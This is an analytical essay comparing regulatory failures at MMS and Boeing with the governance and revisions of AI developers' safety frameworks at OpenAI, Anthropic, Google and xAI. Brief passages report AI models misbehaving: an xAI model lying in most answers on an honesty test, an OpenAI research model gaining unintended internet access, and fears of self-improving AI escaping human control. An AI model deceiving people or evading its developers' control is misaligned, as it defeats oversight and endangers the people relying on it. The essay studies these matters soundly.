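The conflict of interest was a background cause of weak regulation, but there is little evidence that it caused this blowout, so Honigsberg's claim goes too far. The companies made the decisions that destroyed the rig, and MMS failed to stop some of those decisions mainly because it had no suitable rule or did not understand what it was approving.

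### Governments that promote, buy and test AI

Governments have reasons to want the AI industry to grow, even though they do not collect royalties on AI models. They expect the industry to bring economic growth and military strength, and they are also customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

MMS collected its royalties whether or not a rig was well run, at least until something went wrong, whereas an army that buys an unreliable AI model has to use it. Defence buyers may therefore insist on careful testing for faults that would affect them. They have less reason to worry about harm to other people, and some may want abilities, such as hacking, that a safety tester would consider dangerous.

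The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models from inside the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The department renamed the centre in June 2025 and gave it a new mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The same small organisation is also the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

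Britain's AI Security Institute has a narrower job, researching serious risks from AI and testing models for them, but it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the use of AI. In February 2025 the government announced the institute's current name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute has tried to avoid the weakness of MMS's technical staff by hiring from the industry. Its early senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Such hiring adds expertise, but it also creates the kind of close ties that Brian complained about at MMS.

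A newer American body, the Super Intelligence Force, has a different mixture of interests. President Trump announced the AI task force on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, the Washington Examiner reported. The intelligence agencies Clayton oversees have their own uses for powerful models.

The parallel with MMS is weak in one important respect. BP needed a permit from MMS to drill, so the agency's faults could lead it to approve something dangerous. None of these three AI bodies licenses models, so a conflict of interest cannot lead them to approve a dangerous one. Their clearest shortcoming is incapacity, which comes from limited legal powers rather than a lack of expertise.

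A conflict of interest could still affect which models they test, what they look for and what they publish. It could also matter later if a government made one of these bodies a licensing agency without changing its other duties. Watt created the conflict at MMS in much the same way, by making an agency that collected revenue a regulator as well.

Outsiders can check what these bodies publish more easily than anything else they do. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be correct, but it also suits an organisation with a mandate to support American AI. An equally critical report on a leading American model, published while its maker was trying to sell it, would be much better evidence of independence.

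## Commercial pressure and mission drift at Boeing and at AI developers

MMS had a conflict of interest from its creation, but a company can develop one slowly. In a popular account of Boeing's decline, engineers ran the company until it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and people who cared mainly about money have run it since. Critics say OpenAI has changed in the same way, but faster. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and was worth more than $500 billion by early 2026.

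### The case that Boeing changed

When Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, Boeing's chief executive, Phil Condit, kept his job. McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became his deputy, and several of Stonecipher's colleagues took powerful posts. People in Seattle joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money, as Useem (2000) reported in *Boeing VS. Boeing*.

Stonecipher wanted an after-tax profit margin of 7 percent, which Boeing had not reached since the 1970s. In 1999 the company sent its managers to classes on putting "shareholder value" first, a former employee recalls in The Lean Thinker's *Boeing* (2024). They learned to base decisions on return on net assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the company uses to earn it. A manager can raise that ratio by earning more or by owning fewer factories and tools. Stonecipher said in 2004 that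 he had meant Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". McMillan's *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline* argues that the company underwent the change described in the title.

In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where its airliner business was, to Chicago. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Boeing 737 MAX*, quote Condit's reason for the distance, which was that a head office close to a main business gets "drawn into day-to-day business operations". One engineer said it had been easier to share doubts with a fellow engineer than to call "a manager 1,500 miles away".

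The best-known figures concern share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, which tends to raise the value of the rest. Boeing had largely avoided buybacks before the merger, according to *The forces behind Boeing's long descent* (Catchpole, 2020). From 2013 it spent $43.4 billion on them, compared with $15.7 billion on research and development for airliners. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the whole company, including its weapons and services divisions, paid for the buybacks, while the research figure covers only airliners. Still, one aerospace consultant told Catchpole that half of the cash Boeing was returning to shareholders could have paid for an entirely new aircraft. In December 2018, less than two months after the Lion Air crash, the board approved another $20 billion in buybacks, though it later shelved the plan.

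Boeing also faced more urgent pressure from Airbus, which announced the A320neo in December 2010, with 15 percent better fuel efficiency than the A320. American Airlines, a longstanding Boeing customer, said it would buy hundreds unless Boeing offered something comparable, and Airbus announced more than 1,200 orders in 2011. According to Larcker and Tayan, a company needs five to nine years to design, build and certify a new aircraft, but only three to five to modify an old one. Boeing announced the 737 MAX, a modified 737, in August 2011.

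Boeing promised that pilots would not need new simulator training, and its contract with Southwest Airlines, the first customer, required it to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA demanded such training. Any safety improvement that required simulator practice could therefore cost Boeing money on every aircraft it delivered to Southwest. Larcker and Tayan link the promise to Boeing's efforts to keep such changes out of the pilots' manuals.

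The managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the clock was an "excitement generator" and that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours of regression testing, which checks that changes to the aircraft's electronics have not broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. But more testing might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing kept its assumption about how quickly pilots would react even after the ten-second simulator result that year.

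### Doubts about the date and the cause

Boeing was already in trouble before the merger with McDonnell Douglas. Useem describes factories that tracked parts with a numbering system from the Second World War and 450 computer systems, few of which could exchange data. Ron Woodard, who ran the airliner business, had offered deep discounts to try to win two-thirds of the market. So many orders followed that Boeing had to stop its 737 and 747 production lines for 25 days in October 1997, two months after the merger. Woodard belonged to the old Boeing, so the company's reckless pursuit of sales evidently did not come from McDonnell Douglas. Condit himself wanted Stonecipher's financial discipline.

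Boeing's engineers went on strike for 40 days in 2000, and their union leader said they were fighting "to save Boeing". They wanted better benefits and were afraid of mediocrity, though with hindsight the remark sounds like an early warning about safety. In emails to Condit, they complained that Boeing, which had no plans for an all-new aircraft at the time, would no longer take big gambles. Many of them would have welcomed more financial risk.

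Other writers identify causes besides the merger. Seattle Business says Boeing was "somewhat bloated" at the time but agrees that the new managers made profit the driving force. Crosscut's *The burden of the 787* (2011) lists efficiency drives copied from Toyota, computerised design and outsourcing alongside the merger, and points out that people who miss the old Boeing tend to forget its bribery scandals. The historian Polly Reed Myers (2015), in *Capitalist Family Values*, finds that Boeing was remaking its "family" culture as early as the Second World War. In a 1943 advertisement, the company boasted of simplifying procedures so that production kept rising despite a shortage of skilled workers. Cranky Flier's *If Boeing Had Taken a Different Path* (2019) also argues that the problems came before the merger, but its example is the troubled 787, which Boeing began in 2003, after the merger.

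The dates don't fit well with the theory that buybacks caused the crashes. When Boeing decided in 2011 to put new engines on the 737, it had suspended buybacks because of the 787's problems, and it did not resume them until 2013. Catchpole's account allows for an indirect link. Boeing outsourced much of the 787 to save money, the aircraft arrived three years late and $25 billion over budget, and the company then did not want to develop another new aircraft.

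Larcker and Tayan list the change of culture among the causes of the 737 MAX's failure, but leave open whether that criticism is valid. There is good evidence that Boeing's priorities changed after 1997, and that cost and schedule shaped the 737 MAX. It is harder to show that the change in priorities caused cost and schedule to have that influence, because a company run by engineers would also have had to respond to the A320neo and might also have chosen the quicker option.

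### Four checks for mission drift

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move from its stated purpose towards commercial aims. Critics can accuse almost any successful company of it, so the accusation needs checks that the company could pass. The table applies four such checks to Boeing.

| Check | Where to look | Boeing after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Charters, official filings, training for managers | From 1999, managers learned to put shareholder value first |
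| Control of the board | Who appoints directors and who can remove them | Shareholders elected the board before and after |
| What the company rewards managers for | Targets, bonuses and shares | Financial measures gained weight, including margins and return on assets |
| Who leaves, and why | Resignations, dismissals and the reasons given | Condit replaced Woodard and several of the old guard in 1998, after the production failure |

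Boeing's priorities changed without any formal change in who controlled the board, so passing that check is not enough to clear a company. The changes in the table happened about two decades before the crashes, so even a company that clearly fails several checks may not be close to an accident.

### OpenAI's mission and its owners

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in the tax forms that OpenAI filed each year as a nonprofit. In the forms for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness the next year. In 2021 it said it aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself, and in 2022 it said that its AI should "safely" benefit humanity. In the form for 2024, which became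 public in November 2025, the mission is only "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, noticed a change in OpenAI's wording and wrote in Claims Journal that the company was putting profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says its wording and approach changed to serve the same goal.

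The absence of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence of mission drift than it looks. OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, although every earlier version mentioned safe AI somewhere. The shorter wording had also been used before. A former director who had helped fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 defended the decision by citing the mission "to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity", and that director is very unlikely to have been trying to play down safety.

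OpenAI also removed the phrase about being free from the need to make money, which is harder to dismiss because its finances were changing in the same direction. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business. It made that change in October 2025, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the business, Microsoft owns about 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest.

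Ebrahim writes that the foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but its control does not depend only on its ownership share. The foundation still appoints every member of the business's board. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can order measures that might include halting a release, and the business's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

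These powers are strong on paper, whereas Boeing's board had no safety committee while the company was developing the 737 MAX. But when Ebrahim wrote in February 2026, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so the people supervising the business were largely the people running it. The foundation's 26 percent share of a $500 billion company is also worth $130 billion, about what OpenAI says the foundation's endowment is worth. If the committee stopped a profitable release, it could make its own foundation poorer, much as MMS could reduce its own budget by slowing drilling.

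### Pressure from employees and partners

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way publicly traded companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice. A bidder who plans to adopt the practice can offer shareholders more than the current share price. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the practice may sell. The directors expect this, so they adopt the practice themselves to keep the share price high and deter the bidder.

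OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their boards unusual protection from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this protection is misdirected because the pressure comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An unhappy ordinary shareholder can only sell, but researchers can leave for a competitor and a supplier of computing power can cut the company off.

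The main evidence is what happened after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which promised them all jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had said that losing it would leave the company's work "effectively paralyzed". Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. In February 2024, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, about 2.8 times the previous year's figure.

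The chapter describes its account of motives as speculative. Staff may have backed Altman because they trusted him, or because the firing took them by surprise. Whatever their reasons, the board had the legal power to fire the chief executive but could not keep him out. A board that wanted to stop a valuable model for safety reasons might also be unable to enforce its decision.

Boeing's engineers accepted unspectacular pay because they loved building aircraft, and they resisted the financial managers. Their counterparts at an AI developer may become very rich if the company grows quickly, so they have more to lose by resisting commercial pressure, though some will do it anyway.

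*Amoral Drift* considers paying staff more shares if the company avoids accidents and fewer if it does not. Such schemes usually run for three years, but the harm from a researcher's work might appear much later. Whoever measured safety would also have great influence over everyone's pay. Kroll and colleagues say that AI companies set staff goals that reward releases and growth, but they give no figures from any particular developer. A company's bonus rules would be better evidence than its mission statement, since people tend to do what they are paid for.

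### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose charter states its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to gain the power to elect three of Anthropic's five directors by 2025. *Amoral Drift* questions this arrangement. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and two had left by early 2025 without being replaced. Only the company and its larger shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might do so if the trustees cost them money, but probably not if the trustees let through something unsafe and profitable.

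Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. According to Fortune, the trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trustees therefore have less to gain from a rising share price than OpenAI's foundation does. The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would not reduce that vote. Their control ends if their number in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

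Of the four checks, Anthropic does best on control of the board. A bidder of the kind Hart and Zingales describe could not take over the company, and outside investors could not install an executive like Stonecipher. This protection also makes the company's direction depend heavily on seven people. If their judgement changes, public shareholders, including any who bought shares because of the safety mission, will have almost no means of objecting.

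Neither the trust nor the founders' vote protects Anthropic from competitive pressure. Airbus put pressure on Boeing without having any shareholder votes there, and OpenAI and Google can do the same to Anthropic.

### Hurried launches and two resignations

Investigators of the 737 MAX could count the test hours that Boeing cut, whereas the evidence that AI developers hurried their safety work in 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from employees' statements.

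David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, complaining that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so the 12 launches came at least once every three and a half months on average. At that pace, a month's delay would take up much of the time before the next launch.

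Robinson objected more broadly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He argued that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require. In an interview with NPR, he repeated that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

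OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) noted that the company had recently paused training and had delayed a model's release over safety concerns, so safety does sometimes affect its schedule. But the pauses came after the Hugging Face break-in, which fits Robinson's description of a company that corrects itself after something has gone wrong.

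Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In his account, researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

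Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the best-known reply in a personal post. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Stanciuc restates this as Anthropic not being on a path to a plan, which is a stronger claim than Hubinger made.

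### What people who leave can tell outsiders

Former employees are most useful as witnesses to their own work. Robinson wrote the safety reports, so he would know whether launch dates left him enough time to write them. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He was well placed to describe what his colleagues believed, but less so to judge how carefully other teams tested the resulting models.

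Outsiders cannot check a claim that a company's culture is broken. If a former employee said that a particular team had asked for three weeks to test a model and got only one week, investigators could compare that with internal records. Congress was able to make such comparisons at Boeing, but only after the crashes.

Some employees who stay may agree with the critics but keep quiet to protect their careers or their shares. Hubinger's post is valuable partly because he criticised his employer's readiness while still working there. The number of departures also doesn't show why people left. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which could mean several things about the company.

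The two resignations also support different conclusions. Robinson's complaint could be evidence of drift if OpenAI used to take more time over its launches. Coxon objects to private companies racing to build this technology, which a developer could do without departing from its founding mission. If he is right, making Anthropic keep its original promises would not be enough.

### An old company and young ones

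Boeing was about a century old when the FAA certified the 737 MAX, and it had engineering habits that no executive had written down. Its financial managers weakened those habits, but some survived the merger. Nearly twenty years after the merger, employees were still asking what would happen if a sensor failed, even though the company gave them poor answers.

AI developers are too young to have much institutional memory to lose. Robinson says he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, which is less time than Boeing spent developing the 737 MAX. New staff at such a company have few colleagues who remember how it handled an earlier failure, and a hurried way of working can become the only one they know.

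OpenAI and Anthropic put their concern about safety in writing when they were founded. Outsiders can compare what the companies do with what they promised, and employees who joined because of those promises have a reason to object when they think the company has broken them. Boeing's directors made no comparable promise. One of them said safety "was just a given", and the board did not regularly discuss it.

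## When the developer can rewrite its own safety rules

Federal rules already bound Boeing, so its directors did not need to put a safety promise in writing. Boeing misapplied those rules when it rated an MCAS failure as merely "major", but it could not rewrite them. After the crashes, investigators could therefore compare Boeing's work with a standard that the company had not written.

An AI developer can change the standard itself. If a planned release would violate the company's framework, the company can delay the release, violate the framework or edit it so that the release complies. The company has to follow its own procedure for edits, but nobody outside it has to agree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company then publishes the new text and lists the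 differences.

Safety frameworks need some revision over time. Companies wrote the first ones when models did little more than chat, and without changes they would by now cover the wrong dangers. Aviation rules change too, but the FAA normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new provision that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

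OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist can get help from another company's model, refusing the same request prevents less harm. But it is easy to be more protective than a careless rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

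Other changes that day loosened some rules and tightened others. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not think persuasion fitted its definition of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It also made AI self-improvement its own tracked category and added Safeguards Reports, which must describe how a model could cause severe harm and how well the protections work. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

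### What the text obliges OpenAI to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, tried to separate what the new framework requires OpenAI to do from what it only permits. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes some actions easy and others hard, as a speed bump discourages fast driving. On their scale, a document can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. They applied this scale to passages about OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks OpenAI tracks with an MIT catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories.

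By their count, the framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories, requests some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. They found that it requires no evaluation, because the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the advisory group, decides its resources, can act without it and can reject its advice. The board may reverse the decision, but it doesn't have to.

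The paper also finds that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" abilities to cause severe harm, since it no longer uses that label. This finding is less convincing because OpenAI had already released o1, which had Medium ratings, under the earlier version, so dropping the label probably changed little.

The main finding also depends partly on the method. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that reasoning no voluntary framework could require anything. They doubt the independence of the board's safety committee because Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped to lead it, but their source is a May 2024 announcement, and Altman left the committee that September. They acknowledge that they examined one document and three sets of decision-makers, and did not study how laws or politics affect the framework's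 use.

Their reading of who can overrule whom still holds, but it cannot predict what the people in charge will do. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI paused work on Astra when the model seemed to be nearing the Critical level, roughly as the framework required.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than OpenAI has and keeps a public log of the changes. The table lists the main changes that loosened or tightened the policy.

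| Date and version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three; wider exception for rivals' behaviour | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 (2.1) | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 (2.2) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
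| February 2026 (3.0) | No promise to pause; strongest security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular Risk Reports, published safety goals, some outside review |
| April 2026 (3.2) | None | The trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 (3.4) | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

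In the October 2024 version, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 text required much less, only that a rival be on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI adds that many people thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

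Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic says the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

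Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. It said its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed by the time they finished. According to RAND, some of the security Anthropic might have needed at higher levels was not yet possible for anyone.

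Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy had also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because admitting otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. According to Model Republic, he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, the pressure this insider described is similar to Boeing's incentive to keep the MCAS rating low.

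GovAI's reviewers disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that the new version had not lowered any existing protection. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

Anthropic has replaced some old requirements with published goals. It calls these goals non-binding and grades its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That goal was to develop an internal method that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

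### Google's changes, and disputes over what a rule means

The first version of Google's framework dates from May 2024, and version 3.1 from April 2026. According to METR, version 3.0 covered harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google therefore had formal rules for something close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking. But Google's framework makes a concession to competition too, because it lets the company match other companies' weaker security.

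A company can also change what a rule requires without editing it. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework called for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Model Republic suspects that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

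OpenAI had a similar dispute the same month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyberattacks. Its framework requires protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before OpenAI uses a model with that rating widely inside the company. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity. The requirement contains no such condition, but the risk description beside it mentions long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's reading is strained but has some basis in the text.

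xAI's case is harder to defend. In August 2025 it set a limit under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not cover coding models.

Boeing's engineers also argued about classification. The FAA could have rejected their answer if it had understood MCAS, but no outside body could settle any of these three disputes before the AI model went on sale.

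### OpenAI's rewrite and its two pauses

OpenAI announced the latest rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and while it was assessing whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Constantin reported that OpenAI had also begun monitoring its models more closely, which required about 20 percent more computing. On August 18, according to Axios, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

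From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of its research models had gained limited internet access. At the end of September, it wrote that structured safety documents should be required to continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By November, it was training frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

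The pauses delayed OpenAI while its rivals kept working, and the September one seems to have gone further than its framework required. The framework ties halting to how capable a model is, and requires only a review of safeguards when they fail. OpenAI could have done the review and carried on training, so the pause suggests that commercial pressure does not always win.

But OpenAI decided when each pause ended, and its formal rules have lagged behind its practice. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It put Astra at that level on September 1, 2026, before finishing the update. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

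### A test for learning and erosion

Barkett and colleagues suggest using revisions like these to tell a company that is learning from one whose standards are slipping. A company that is learning would change its rules after getting new information about safety, and would qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If its standards were slipping, the changes would follow competitive events, the wording would grow more permissive, and provisions about matching rivals would become more entrenched. They call this a partial test and leave it to others to carry out. The table is a rough attempt at the test, using four revisions.

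| Revision | Safety information behind it | Competitive or commercial pressure | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | None specific to the clause | More companies building frontier models | Erosion |
| Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, May 2025 | A new analysis of who might steal a model | Anthropic was about to apply the standard | Undecided |
| Anthropic's removal of the pause, February 2026 | Tests could not settle whether models had passed a threshold | Fear of falling behind less careful rivals | Erosion, with some learning |
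| OpenAI's rewrite, from August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | No clear link | Learning |

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for leaving insiders out. It expected the main danger from biological weapons to come from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and few employees would be able to steal the model. But it narrowed the standard in the same month the standard first took effect. The public log cannot show whether the analysis came before anyone noticed how hard the stricter version would be to meet, though internal records might.

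On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had passed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it revised its safety rules, removing that threshold and keeping only a higher one. Outsiders can't infer the reason from the change alone, because a company might make it after learning that its threshold was badly drawn, or to avoid the consequences of a threshold it was about to cross.

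The timing of a revision is also weak evidence of competitive pressure when the industry moves this fast. Suppose a company has two main rivals, and each launches an important model every three and a half months on average, at irregular intervals. A revision on a randomly chosen day would then have about a 44 percent chance of falling within a month after a rival's launch (1 − e^(−2/3.5) ≈ 0.44), so a competitive event will often precede a revision by chance. A rival's launch may also provide real information about safety, for example by showing that a dangerous ability has arrived earlier than expected.

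The wording of the provisions about competitors is better evidence, because it does not depend on timing. In 2023, Anthropic's exception covered only an extreme emergency. By 2024, it covered any sufficiently advanced rival that was less careful. OpenAI added its own clause in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic made its strongest measures depend on competitors from the start. This is the entrenchment that Barkett and colleagues predict. Both companies were also adding reports, reviews and new risk categories during this period, so they seem to have become more open about the risks they take and less committed to stopping.

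### A threshold met, on paper

On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This fits poorly with a simple story of erosion, because a company whose standards were slipping would be expected to keep finding that it had not reached its thresholds. METR had already found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models crossed the threshold in July.

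Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The November 10 version contained the announcement and dropped a sentence saying that none of the company's current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, which may partly explain this candour.

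The admission also required less of Anthropic than it once would have. Meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and a report for outside review. It has to delay work only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong safety case and that Anthropic's own precautions are worse. It can therefore continue if it believes that a careless competitor will soon have a comparable model.

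This supports Karnofsky's argument that a lighter penalty makes it easier for a company to be honest about its models. But a lighter penalty also makes that honesty less useful, because a threshold is useful mainly for what happens after a company crosses it.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

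Anthropic did weaken its pledges, most clearly in February 2026. The company announced that revision and explained it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it, though the word fits the threshold announcement better. The signatories include Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed. People with such different views probably distrust Anthropic for different reasons, and the number of signatories adds no evidence about its safety work.

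Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes closest to a reply in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he did not present it as one. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its example pushes other companies to be more careful. He thinks a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but does not say what evidence would persuade it.

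Amodei also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators at every frontier developer, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. GovAI had urged something similar after the February revision. Its reviewers argued that if Anthropic could not justify pausing alone, by its own logic it should press harder for rules that also bind its competitors.

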